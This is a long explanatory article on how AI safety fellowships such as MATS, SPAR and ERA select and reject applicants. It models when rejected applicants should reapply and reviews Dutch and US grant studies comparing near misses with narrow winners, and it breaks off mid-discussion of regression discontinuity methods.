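# Rejected applicants in AI safety: near misses, discouragement and reapplication

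## How AI safety programs turn people away, and who counts as a near miss

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A common way into the field is a fellowship, a usually paid program of two or three months in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced researcher. These programs get far more applicants than they can take, and they reject thousands a year, some of them narrowly. Some rejected applicants try again in the next round, some find a different way in, and some go back to what they were doing before. No selection process is perfect, so that last group probably includes people the field could have used, though how many is unknown.

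MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs in Berkeley and London, is among the best known of these programs. The round that starts in January 2027 offers twelve weeks of full-time research with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. They can then apply for another six to twelve months of funding. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got it. A rejected applicant may therefore miss out on more than a year of paid research.

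MATS divides its places among streams, each run by one mentor or team with its own research agenda and selection process. This suits research, where the fit between a mentor and a junior colleague matters a lot, but it also makes it harder to say which rejected applicants came close.

### How a selection runs

The summer 2026 round had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and selected the broad research areas, or tracks, that interested them. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

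In the second stage a language model graded each remaining applicant's materials against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models, MATS combined the grades like this:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution grade was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research skills grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was direct, adjacent or distant from the streams they had applied to. The same CV can therefore pass or fail depending on which streams the applicant chooses. For example, if grades run from 0 to 10, an 8 for research skills adds 4.0 points to the composite when the experience counts as direct and 2.4 when it counts as distant.

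In the third stage, the remaining candidates applied to particular streams. Mentors read the applications, invited some candidates to an interview or a work test (a short sample of the job), and ranked the ones they wanted. The highest-ranked candidates got offers, and those ranked lower went on a waitlist.

Of 2,203 applicants, 126 got an offer. The other 2,077 stopped at very different points, as the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* make it possible to work out:

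| Where the applicant stopped | People | Share of those without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| At the first screen | 212 | 10% |
| At the composite score | 1,187 | 57% |
| Applied to streams, got no interview or work test | 285 | 14% |
| Got an interview or work test, but no stream ranked them | 330 | 16% |
| Ranked by a stream and waitlisted | 63 | 3% |

About two-thirds of the people without an offer had stopped before the mentors' review began. The counts in the middle of the table are less reliable than the offer and waitlist counts at the end, because MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at the third stage, while the funnel analysis counts 804.

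### How hard it is to get in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of the people who filled in the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The summer 2026 figure is 5.7%, which falls between those two rates, so it is unclear whether the odds kept getting worse after the large drop between 2022 and 2025.

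The number of applicants has still grown, though unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications over five successive rounds ending in summer 2026 (the last figure includes seven duplicates). Part of the final jump may come from a shorter initial form, which attracts more applicants. Under the new process, people wrote for specific streams only after passing the earlier cuts.

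The odds also depend on the track. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4% of applicants who selected the empirical track, 3.8% of those who selected policy and strategy, and 2.2% of those who selected compute infrastructure. Applicants could select several tracks, so these groups overlap, and someone counted under one track may have received an offer from another.

Other fellowships are about as selective. Pivotal, a nine-week program in London with a cohort of around 25, says it accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programs accept 1–5%. ERA, in Cambridge, does not give an overall rate. Its winter 2027 intake is 30 to 35 fellows, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and only about the top 20% of applicants get a first interview, according to its *About the Fellowship*.

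SPAR is easier to get into because it is online and unpaid. People apply to individual projects, each with its own mentor. SPAR's *Advice for applying* breaks down the fall 2025 results by how many projects each person applied to. Of those who applied to one or two, 13% got a place, compared with 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. SPAR evaluates each application separately, but the extra applications may not explain the whole difference, because people who send ten may well be keener or better prepared than people who send one.

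Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for a single round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks that many of the new applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly. The rise in strong applications matters more for rejected applicants than the overall acceptance rate does, because extra weak applications lower that rate without making it harder for a capable person to get in. If the number of places doesn't keep pace with the number of strong applications, the program has to turn away more people it would have been happy to take.

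### The kinds of rejected applicant

A near miss is an applicant rejected by a small margin. In the clearest case, the person could have done the work but the program ran out of places. SPAR tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than openings and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

Most rejected applicants are probably not near misses. Some need to take a course or finish a project before they could be useful to a mentor. SPAR suggests that technical applicants work through the ARENA training curriculum or replicate a published paper. Others have applied to the wrong track. A good policy writer who applies to a stream that needs an engineer will lose to engineers, and SPAR warns that "brilliant" people miss out in this way. Still others would be unlikely to fit even after more training, which is uncomfortable for a program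 to tell them.

Some people could do the work but can't attend, and a rejection for that reason is not evidence about their ability. MATS normally expects 40 hours a week, and fellows from outside the United States need a J-1 visa to work from Berkeley. Someone who can't get one may be able to work from the London office instead, but MATS doesn't provide visa support there, and it decides on remote places case by case, largely on the mentor's preference. ERA does sponsor visas, but fellows who are students have to arrange a break from their degrees.

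The categories overlap, and an applicant who gets a short, generic email can't tell which one they are in, even though the sensible response depends heavily on it. A near miss should usually apply again. Someone who picked the wrong track should also apply again, but somewhere else, and someone who isn't ready might do better to wait a year. So a program can't tell from its reapplication rate alone whether it is keeping the right people.

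### Why the margin is hard to measure

Near misses are harder to identify at MATS, which has around 100 mentors and no single pass mark, than they would be in a program with one exam. There, they would be the applicants who scored a few points below the pass mark.

Streams also select for different skills. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection records and found that streams in interpretability, which study the inner workings of AI models, gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills. Streams on control and oversight, which look for ways to supervise AI systems that might misbehave, favoured software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test what models are capable of, applicants with higher soft-skills grades were slightly less likely to be selected. An applicant could therefore narrowly miss a place in one stream and be far from getting one in another.

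The composite score is only a rough stand-in for the missing line, because it is good at finding people who are far from a place but much worse at finding those who are close to one. If one applicant whom some stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked are drawn at random from the whole pool, the ranked applicant has the higher composite score 82% of the time. When both are drawn from the people who reached the third stage, where all the near misses are, that falls to 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

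Of the 108 people who accepted a MATS offer in summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their preference list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. In the winter 2027 round, MATS decides offers through a matching process that combines mentors' and applicants' rankings, so whether the person a mentor ranks fifth gets in can depend on where the four people ranked higher would rather go.

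One MATS stream produces an identifiable group of near misses. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, selects his fellows through a trial. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) advertised a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, about eight of whom would continue to the twelve-week in-person phase. The other two dozen or so would have beaten most applicants and completed five weeks of work without getting a place. They are near misses for that stream, but this doesn't show how other mentors would have ranked them.

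ERA, by contrast, chooses its fellows first and then finds each of them a mentor, so "just below the line" has a more definite meaning there, at least within each of its three subject areas.

The number of near misses at MATS depends on how they are defined. Counting only the waitlist gives 63 people, or 3% of those without an offer. Adding everyone who got an interview or a work test gives 393, or 19%, and counting everyone who reached the third stage gives 678, or a third. The waitlist is the most defensible choice, since at least one stream had ranked each person on it. But it is probably too strict, because someone left unranked by a very popular stream might have ranked first in a less popular one. At SPAR in fall 2025, applications per project ranged from five to 249.

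### The part that chance plays

Near the cutoff, who gets in is partly luck. MATS describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy". In three past cohorts, application contents accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The standard coding test predicted fairly well who would get in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. Both comparisons with mentor ratings cover only admitted applicants, who had passed the same filters and so vary less than the full pool, which tends to shrink any correlation. Third-stage applicants with the lowest composite scores were almost never ranked, so selection isn't random overall. But the measures work worst in the narrow band near the cutoff, which includes both near misses and the people who just beat them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*,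 the blogger yeedrag (2025) described spending about 61 hours applying to seven programs. MATS and another program, MARS, rejected yeedrag, despite a perfect score on the MATS coding test, while ERA and Astra, a fellowship at the Berkeley research centre Constellation, made offers. SPAR also sent a rejection, but two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch to ask about the result and were surprised by it, and yeedrag got a place after a talk with Kairos. This is a single case, from someone who did well in the end, but an applicant with the same abilities who had applied only to MATS and MARS would have received no offers.

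The evidence concerns what happens to that second applicant, and there are three questions to answer. The first is whether rejected people apply again, and whether those who do are the ones a program would want back. The second is whether the rejection itself changes what they go on to achieve, compared with what the same people would have achieved with a place. The third is whether a program can change either of these through what it tells the people it rejects or what it does for them afterwards.

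## What a simple model says about rejection and trying again

A simple model with invented figures can help in thinking about these questions. Suppose that 30% of a fellowship's applicants are strong and 70% are weak. A strong applicant has a 20% chance of getting in each time they apply, and a weak one has a 2% chance. The program then accepts 7.4% of first-time applicants, a bit more than the 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026. Two groups are enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of persistence, though real applicants don't divide so neatly.

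### What an applicant can learn from rejections

Applicants don't know for certain which group they belong to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that someone with n rejections and no offers is strong:

chance of being strong = (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ)

The numerator is the share of all applicants who are strong and have n rejections, and the denominator is the share of all applicants who have n rejections. One rejection lowers the chance of being strong only from 30% to 26%, because nearly everyone gets one. Five rejections lower it to about 13%, and ten to 5%. Still, a third of strong applicants (0.8⁵) get five rejections in a row, and the field would lose all of them if everyone gave up at that point.

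The number of rejections is also a crude measure, because it leaves out how far each application got. Suppose strong applicants get an interview 40% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. Someone rejected five times without an interview then has only a 4% chance of being strong. If one of the five rejections came after an interview, the chance is 31%, about the same as before they applied anywhere.

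The simple model assumes that each rejection is independent of the others. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school admissions, explains that when admissions at different programs are correlated, a rejection from one is evidence about the applicant's chances at the others, and the usual methods for choosing where to apply no longer work.

The results of one person's AI safety applications are probably correlated. yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions, and mostly copied the polished answers from the MATS form into the others. A weak answer reused this way can lead to rejection from several programs. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of having each stream review them separately. An applicant rejected on the composite score that round had therefore received one low score rather than a series of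 rejections from mentors.

A small change to the model shows what happens when an applicant's rejections share a cause. Suppose half of the strong applicants have a CV that hides their ability, so they get in only 2% of the time, the same rate as weak applicants. The other half get in 38% of the time, which keeps the average for strong applicants at 20%. Five rejections now lower the chance that an applicant is strong to 19% instead of 13%, and ten lower it to 18% instead of 5%. After ten rejections, almost all the strong applicants still without an offer are those whose CVs hide their ability. They are rejected as often as weak applicants, so further rejections reveal almost nothing about who is strong.

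Rejections that share a cause are weaker evidence about the applicant, but a worse sign for the next application if nothing changes. In this version of the model, the average applicant who has been rejected five times has a 2.6% chance on the sixth try with the same CV. If a better CV made everyone's real ability visible, the chance would be 8.9%.

There is some evidence that successive applications aren't independent. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists about their applications for federal grants. It started with the simple formula that the chance of having no grant after n tries is (1 − funding rate)ⁿ. At a 20% funding rate, 51% of people who apply once a year would have no grant after three years.

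They then checked the formula against 50 respondents who had applied both in 2009–11 and in 2012. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the earlier period, 17 won again. Of the 15 who hadn't, one won in 2012. Von Hippel and von Hippel attribute this to the Matthew effect, in which early success raises the chance of later success. But a mix of strong and weak applicants would produce the same kind of gap even if winning a grant had no effect on anyone's later chances. The group without an earlier grant was also very small.

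### What the return rate changes

The return rate, r, is the share of rejected applicants who apply again. In the model, it determines how many people eventually get in. Researchers have measured it among grant applicants, and MATS's records allow a rough estimate for one fellowship.

Call the chance per application a, and the chance of ever getting in p. An applicant either gets in now, with chance a, or gets a rejection and comes back, with chance (1 − a)r, and is then in the same position as before. So p = a + (1 − a)rp, which rearranges to:

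p = a / (1 − (1 − a)r)

With a return rate of 0.5, 33% of strong applicants and 4% of weak ones eventually get in. With a return rate of 0.9, these rise to 71% and 17%. Strong applicants gain more percentage points, but their chance only roughly doubles, while that of weak applicants roughly quadruples. Weak applicants also apply more often, about 8.5 times on average instead of 2, and 83% of them still never get in.

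Suppose the program encourages only near misses, by writing to everyone it rejected after an interview. If 90% of them reapply and other rejected applicants still reapply half the time, the share of strong applicants who eventually get in rises from 33% to 38%, and the share of weak ones stays at about 4%. The gain for strong applicants is much smaller than when the program encourages everyone, because three-quarters of their rejections come without an interview and so without encouragement.

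The formula also assumes that the chance of success stays the same with each application, which is too pessimistic for people who improve. *Ten Simple Rules to becoming a principal investigator* reports 2015 success rates for R01 grants, the main research grants of the US National Institutes of Health: about 30% for resubmitted proposals, compared with 10% for first submissions. These figures don't show that a typical rejected applicant could triple their odds by trying again, because people choose whether to resubmit, and those who do probably often came close the first time. They also have reviewers' comments to work from, which offer much more guidance than a two-line rejection email.

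### The objection that places are fixed

In the model so far, a program accepts more people whenever more good ones apply. A program with a fixed number of places can't do that. If more rejected people reapply to such a program, everyone's chance of getting in falls. Reapplication then affects who gets in, but not how many people do.

The table applies the model to a program that gets 1,000 new applicants each round, 300 of them strong, plus whoever returns from earlier rounds. Where the number of places is fixed, the model lowers everyone's chance of an offer by the same proportion until offers match places, and leaves interview rates unchanged.

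| Who the program encourages | Strong people admitted | Weak people admitted | Applications per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 27 | 1,870 |
| Everyone, and places grow | 214 | 119 | 7,000 |
| Near misses, and places grow | 115 | 28 | 1,980 |
| Everyone, with places fixed | 97 | 31 | 8,850 |
| Near misses, with places fixed | 103 | 24 | 2,020 |

When the number of places is fixed, encouraging everyone to reapply isn't worthwhile. The program handles almost five times as many applications and ends up with slightly fewer strong people. Encouraging only near misses helps a little, adding three strong people while increasing applications by 8%.

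An individual can still be right to reapply. Roebber and Schultz (2011), in *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding*, compare submitting extra grant proposals to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Extra proposals take time to write and review but don't create more money. In their computer simulation of a funding agency, a scientist's best strategy was to send many proposals once available funding fell below 10–15%. Most fellowships that publish an acceptance rate have one well below that, although a simulation of established scientists may not carry over to people seeking a first fellowship.

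Roebber and Schultz also simulated a rule that made repeatedly unsuccessful scientists sit out for a year. The rule cut the reviewing load by 34%, but it also lowered the success rate of scientists who applied less often from 25% to 12.5%, because it mostly removed the weaker frequent applicants and left everyone else competing with the stronger ones.

The European Research Council (ERC) has a rule of this kind that depends on the applicant's score. For most of its 2027 grants, the ERC (2026) excludes anyone whose first-step score was a B in the previous year or a C, which is lower, in either of the two previous years. Applicants who passed the first step but were rejected later can reapply immediately. In effect, the rule sets the return rate to zero for a while for people who were far from a grant and doesn't change it for near misses.

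In April 2026 the ERC tried to go further by announcing longer bans on resubmission. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reported that applications to many of its calls were growing by more than 30% a year, and that some panels had over 250 proposals to assess. Within two weeks the ERC had withdrawn most of the new bans, after more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. They argued, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*, that many breakthroughs the ERC had funded "emerged only after earlier rejections and iterative refinement". That is a good argument against shutting out people who are improving, but letting them reapply doesn't increase the number of grants.

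### Whether the objection holds in AI safety

One could reply to the objection that programs can grow, that rejected people can enter the field by other routes, or that a larger pool lets programs choose better people. Weronika Żurek's spring 2026 review of talent constraints in AI safety is relevant to all three replies, but it is limited evidence. Żurek had been around the field for four months and worked mainly from other people's posts, many of them by MATS staff and a few grantmakers.

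The first reply is partly right. Żurek reports, from research she had not yet published, that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Those programs are limited by the number of applicants who meet the bar, so a strong applicant who returns fills a place that would otherwise stay empty.

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and says the field is short of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Adding fellowship places may therefore just mean that people are rejected later, when they apply for jobs. An extra fellow adds to the field only if they go on to do work that nobody equally good would have done instead.

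The case for other routes fits Żurek's findings better, because the shortages she describes are mostly outside junior research. She says the field is short of research managers, experienced operations staff, people to run training programs, and grantmakers, of whom she cites a count of 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. Someone with ten years of management experience who keeps missing out on research fellowships might be more useful in one of those jobs. But senior roles are no easier for a recent graduate to get than a fellowship, and Żurek has heard that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

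Whether a larger pool leads to better selection depends on how well programs can recognise strong applicants. The model assumes that a strong applicant's chance stays at ten times a weak one's however many people apply. A program with more strong applicants to choose from could raise its bar and improve on that ratio, but it could also do worse. Even the best assessment methods are only moderately correlated with job performance, as Żurek notes, and programs with thousands of applications have very little time for each. If many weak applicants returned, reviewers would have even less. The argument that a larger pool improves selection is therefore much more convincing when the people returning are mostly near misses.

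### When to apply again

The usual advice in and around AI safety is to apply. In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash suggest about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and about five for someone who isn't, and they think 50 is probably too many. They argue mostly that applying takes little time. A first form often takes 30 minutes to two hours, which may be less than people spend agonising over whether to fill it in. They also think applicants are bad at predicting which jobs they'll be offered. In 2019 Michael applied for about 20 roles and received two offers, both for jobs that hadn't seemed like a good fit.

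An unsuccessful application can still lead to a job elsewhere. In a reply to Michael and Akash, someone who helps fill jobs at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, described searching its lists of past applicants and connecting several rejected people with other employers. One went to a think tank and soon afterwards to a very influential role in the White House.

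Low acceptance rates are a weaker reason not to apply than they seem. Pivotal tells potential applicants that its own low rate shouldn't be the main factor in their decision. In the model, each applicant's chance is either 20% or 2%, and 7.4% is only the average across applicants. Applying is one of the few ways to find out which chance they have.

Another reason to stop is the time an application takes, which also rises quickly after the first form. yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on stream-specific questions and three on a work test. If each try takes 22 hours, a first application breaks even in the model when a place is worth about 300 hours of the applicant's time. For another try to break even, the place has to be worth about 500 hours after five rejections and about 740 after ten. These figures are somewhat high because most people are rejected before putting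 in all the hours. A place may well be worth 740 hours to someone who badly wants to do this work, but it probably isn't to someone with a good job who is only curious.

von Hippel and von Hippel are more cautious than Michael and Akash. They suggest avoiding grant programs that fund 20% of proposals or fewer, unless the researcher has better odds than most or is willing to write at least two proposals a year. But the average proposal in their survey took the lead researcher 116 hours, so the advice doesn't transfer directly to a form that takes an afternoon.

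A middle course is to keep applying but spend less time on each application. *When in doubt, apply*, by Vaidehi, recommends building one solid CV and adapting it, because long hours on a single application leave less time for others and make the rejection hurt more. Vaidehi had by then received at least ten rejections from jobs and grants in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, and about 100 from elsewhere. Adapting one CV is sensible, but it makes applications more likely to share the same fault, so it works best if somebody who knows the field reads the CV first.

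Michael and Akash also acknowledge that while one rejection is very little evidence, lots of them for the same type of role are "a decent bit of evidence". In the model, a strong applicant who followed their advice and sent 20 independent applications would have a 99% chance of at least one offer, and someone with 20 rejections would have less than a 1% chance of being strong. But in the version where half of the strong applicants have a bad CV, someone with 20 rejections still has an 18% chance of being strong. Whether to give up therefore depends less on the number of rejections than on whether the applications really differed from one another.

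This is a reason to change something before stopping altogether. School applicants do something similar when they add a less competitive "safety school" to their list. According to *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024), the standard model of applying to several schools doesn't predict this, because it treats the schools' decisions as independent. Adding a safety school makes sense if the decisions are correlated, because an applicant rejected by one selective school is then more likely to be rejected by the next.

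For a rejected fellowship applicant, the equivalent might be a part-time SPAR project, a replication of a published paper, or an email to a researcher whose work they know well. Each gives different evidence to a different person. An applicant who has reached interviews can reasonably keep applying to similar programs as well. One who has had many rejections and no interviews should probably try a different route first, and return to the fellowships when they have something new to put on the form.

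## Grant applicants who narrowly won or lost

People who get into a selective program usually do better afterwards than people who don't, but they may have been stronger to begin with. The cleanest way to measure the effect of rejection itself would be to accept applicants at random and follow both groups for years. Research funders rarely do that, but they do score or rank applicants and keep the records. The next best method is to use those records to compare near misses with narrow wins, meaning applicants accepted by a small margin. Two large studies have done this, one of Dutch grants and one of American grants, and they seem to disagree about which group does better afterwards.

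### How the comparison works

Both studies use regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff, assuming that which side they fell on is close to chance. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that score 80 or more. An applicant who scores 95 probably wrote a better proposal than one who scores 60. But if two applicants score 80.2 and 79.8, only the first gets a grant, even though their proposals are about equally good and a different reviewer might have ranked them the other way round.

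The researcher then plots some later outcome, such as the share of applicants who become professors, against the score. If only ability mattered, the share would rise smoothly through 80. A sudden jump at 80 needs another explanation, and the grant is the only thing that changes abruptly there. So:

effect of winning = average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it

Few people score almost exactly 80, so the researcher has to include some who are a little further away. A wider band of scores includes more people, but the two groups differ more in ability. The researcher has to correct for that difference by fitting a line or curve to outcomes by score and measuring the jump at the cutoff.

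Nobody can prove that narrowly winning or losing was close to chance, but some checks can show when it wasn't. The two groups should look alike before the decision, for example in how much they had already published. Outcomes shouldn't jump at scores where the funding decision stays the same, such as between two groups of winners. A cluster of applicants just above the line would suggest that they or friendly reviewers had nudged scores over it.

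Even if a study passes all these checks, its result holds only near the cutoff. An applicant who scored 40 differs from one who scored 95 in many ways besides the grant, so the method can't isolate the effect of rejection on the lower scorer. At MATS, the result would apply to people like those on the waitlist, but not to the far larger group who were rejected at the composite score stage. The method also measures only the difference between winning and losing. If winners end up ahead, it can't show whether the grant helped them or the rejection set the others back.

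### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied grants from the Dutch research council, NWO. Its Veni grant gives €250,000 to recent PhD graduates, and its Vidi grant gives up to €800,000 to mid-career researchers. NWO awarded the Veni strictly in order of evaluation scores, so every winner scored higher than every loser in the same competition. Bol and colleagues counted the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition as narrow wins and the two highest-ranked losers as near misses.

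Of the applicants who narrowly won a Veni, 26% later won a Vidi, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. Bol and colleagues also compared applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list and found no other significant difference, as one would expect if the Veni itself produced the gap. The gap appeared among men and women and across academic fields.

The funding gap between narrow winners and near misses also grew over time. Bol and colleagues added up what each person won in four later competitions, two Dutch and two European. Not counting the Veni, narrow winners were ahead by an average of about €40,000 after four years and about €180,000 after eight. When near misses did win a later grant, it was about as large as those narrow winners got, so the difference came almost entirely from how often they won. The best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants in the data ended up about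 €450,000 apart, so falling just above rather than just below the funding line accounted for 40% of that spread.

By 2018, 10 to 16 years after applying, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

The narrow winners didn't gain this lead by publishing more. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, but neither measure jumped at the cutoff. Bol and colleagues suggest that later committees may have taken a Veni as a sign of quality, and that winners may have had more time and money to prepare a good Vidi proposal. Under either explanation, the near misses fell behind people who were no more able.

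Other Dutch evidence is more mixed. *Up or out* (Gerritsen, van der Wiel and Plug, 2013) studied the same family of grants and also found that winning one raised the chance of a successful career in science. But six years after applying, winners were ten percentage points less likely to have a permanent contract, even among those who had stayed in academia. Perhaps a grant lets people live on temporary funding for longer, and the advantage in permanent posts comes only later. Some early awards may make little difference. *Getting off to a flying start* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) studied an NWO grant that pays early-career researchers to work abroad, and found no significant effect on whether people left academia, how much they published or how often others cited them.

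### How much of the gap comes from not applying

Bol and colleagues also found that 59% of the narrow winners later applied for a Vidi, but only 40% of the near misses did. This is the participation effect, the part of the Matthew effect that arises because rejected people apply less often afterwards. Their supplementary analyses indicate that most of the difference came from people who had stayed in academia and in the country but chose not to apply.

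Many of them didn't know how close they had come. Ruesink and Non (2019), in *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie*, reanalysed the same data for the Dutch economics journal *ESB*, and they point out that NWO didn't tell applicants their rank. The counts they published make it possible to follow each group from one grant to the next:

| Place in the Veni ranking | Applicants | Applied for a Vidi | Won a Vidi | Won, among those who applied |
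|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 places below the line | 137 | 31% | 12% | 40% |
| 3 or 4 places below | 203 | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| 1 or 2 places below (near misses) | 249 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 or 2 places above (narrow wins) | 241 | 59% | 25% | 43% |
| 3 or 4 places above | 239 | 62% | 22% | 36% |
| 5 or 6 places above | 186 | 69% | 27% | 39% |

Near misses applied for a Vidi at almost the same rate as people three or four places below the line. That makes sense if nobody had told them that they were different. (The counts give 25% for the narrow wins' overall chance of a Vidi, slightly below the 26% that Bol and colleagues report.)

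To estimate how much the participation effect matters, it helps to split the chance of winning into two parts:

share who win = share who apply × success rate among those who apply

In the published figures, 59% of narrow winners later applied and 44% of those applicants won, so 26% of all narrow winners won a later grant. Among near misses, 40% applied and 25% of those applicants won, or 10% of all near misses, which leaves a gap of 16 percentage points. If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners but still won 25% of the time, just under 15% of them would have won. That would close about 4.8 points of the gap, or 30%.

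One could also value the missing applications at the narrow wins' success rate of 44%. The near misses were 19 points less likely to apply, and 0.19 × 0.44 is 8.4 points, or about half the gap. Neither answer is more correct. The 3.6-point difference between them is the part of the gap that exists only because near misses both applied less and won less often when they applied. Participation therefore explains somewhere between 30% and 50% of the gap, and the lower success rate explains the rest.

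This split is rough, mainly because the people who apply after a rejection aren't a random sample of those rejected. Near misses who try for a Vidi may have an especially good idea or a strong CV, while narrow winners may apply without either. If so, the near misses who didn't apply would have won less than 25% of the time, and participation explains less than the calculation suggests. The two parts also affect each other. Someone who expects the Vidi committee to count the missing Veni against them has a good reason not to apply, so the committee may be partly responsible for the low application rate.

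The numbers are also small. The near misses won 25 of 99 applications, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. Widening the comparison to all six places on each side of the line raises the participation share to between 53% and 72%. The answer therefore depends a lot on the width of the band, though some of the increase may come from larger differences in ability between the two groups.

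Ruesink and Non think that participation is the main cause of the Matthew effect here, and perhaps the only one. They repeated the comparison using only people who had applied for a Vidi. The success rate still jumped at the cutoff, but it varied so much elsewhere that they didn't trust the jump. People five or six places below the cutoff, for instance, won a Vidi about as often as the narrow winners.

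Bol and colleagues objected in the same journal, in *Winnaarseffect bij NWO niet alleen verklaard door aanvragen* (2019), that this comparison discards the assumption that makes the method work. Near misses and narrow winners are alike when they apply for the Veni, but rejection affects who later applies for a Vidi, so the two groups of Vidi applicants may no longer be alike. Even leaving that aside, they argued, winning a Veni raises the chance of applying for a Vidi by only about 50%, while it raises the chance of winning one by 100% to 150%, so participation would account for a minority of the effect.

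The objection to the method is right, so the lack of a clear jump among Vidi applicants is not evidence that committees treat everyone equally. The objection is also a reason to doubt any precise split, including the one above. The first version of the calculation is probably more useful to a funder that wants its near misses back, because it estimates how much of the gap would close if they returned and nothing else changed, which is about a third. To close the rest, the funder would have to look at how its committees treat people without an earlier grant.

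Both sides agree that it is worth getting more near misses to reapply. In the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol suggests that funders contact them and encourage them to try for the next grant. The original paper proposes telling rejected applicants how close they came, and describes this as costless. Ruesink and Non like the idea but doubt that description, since committees would have to rank the applicants they reject more carefully.

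### Early-career grants in the United States

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005. An R01 pays $1.3 million over five years on average, so much more was at stake than in the Dutch competition. They counted scientists as junior if they had first applied for an R01 within the previous three years. They then followed each scientist for ten years through grant records and a large publication database.

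NIH rejects about half of all applications without panel discussion or a score. Everyone in the study had therefore already passed one cut, rather like the people who reach the third stage at MATS. NIH doesn't follow the scores quite as strictly as NWO, and its cutoff varies between panels and years. Wang and colleagues inferred each cutoff from the funding decisions, using the third-worst funded score. They looked at people within five points of the cutoff on a scale from 100 to 500, which gave them 561 narrow wins and 623 near misses.

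Applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost looked similar on ten measures taken before the decision, including earlier publications, citations and previous applications. A test found no significant bunching of scores on either side of the funding cutoff.

Many near misses then stopped appearing in the NIH records. Researchers call this attrition, meaning that people leave a field's pool of grant applicants or researchers. A year after the decision, the share still active was about 11 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow wins. Based on a regression discontinuity estimate, a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Some of these people may have continued their research at a company or with other funding, so disappearing from the system isn't the same as leaving science. The effect is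 still large for one narrow rejection, given that these people had spent many years training for this work.

The near misses who stayed active later produced more highly cited work than the narrow wins, a finding called the early-career setback effect. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for narrow wins. Five years after publication, the near misses' papers had an average of 32.3 citations, compared with 27.0 for narrow wins. Both groups published about the same number of papers. The near misses' lead wasn't limited to citations, as their papers were also more likely to report a clinical trial (4.8% against 3.2%).

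The effect is less certain than the first p-values suggest. The simplest test of the difference in hit rates gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every paper as separate evidence, even though a single productive scientist may have written dozens. When Wang and colleagues instead counted hit papers per person, the near misses had about two more each over ten years, or 19% more. The p-value for that difference was 0.107, so a gap of that size would turn up by chance fairly often.

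They also tried to rule out other explanations by matching, which means sorting people into groups with similar records and backgrounds and discarding anyone without a counterpart on the other side of the line. They matched on earlier applications, recent hit papers, gender, ethnicity and the standing of the applicant's institution, which left 475 near misses and 453 narrow wins. The near misses still did better, with 16.4% of their papers becoming hits, compared with 14.0% for the narrow winners. But matching can only account for measured differences, so it can't rule out differences in determination, which isn't in the records.

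Regression discontinuity handles unmeasured differences between applicants better. NIH sometimes funds a proposal below the funding line or passes over one above it, so Wang and colleagues used "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. This method divides the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the chance of getting a grant. For example, if crossing the line raises the chance of funding by 80 percentage points and an outcome by 4 points, the estimated effect of the funding is 5 points.

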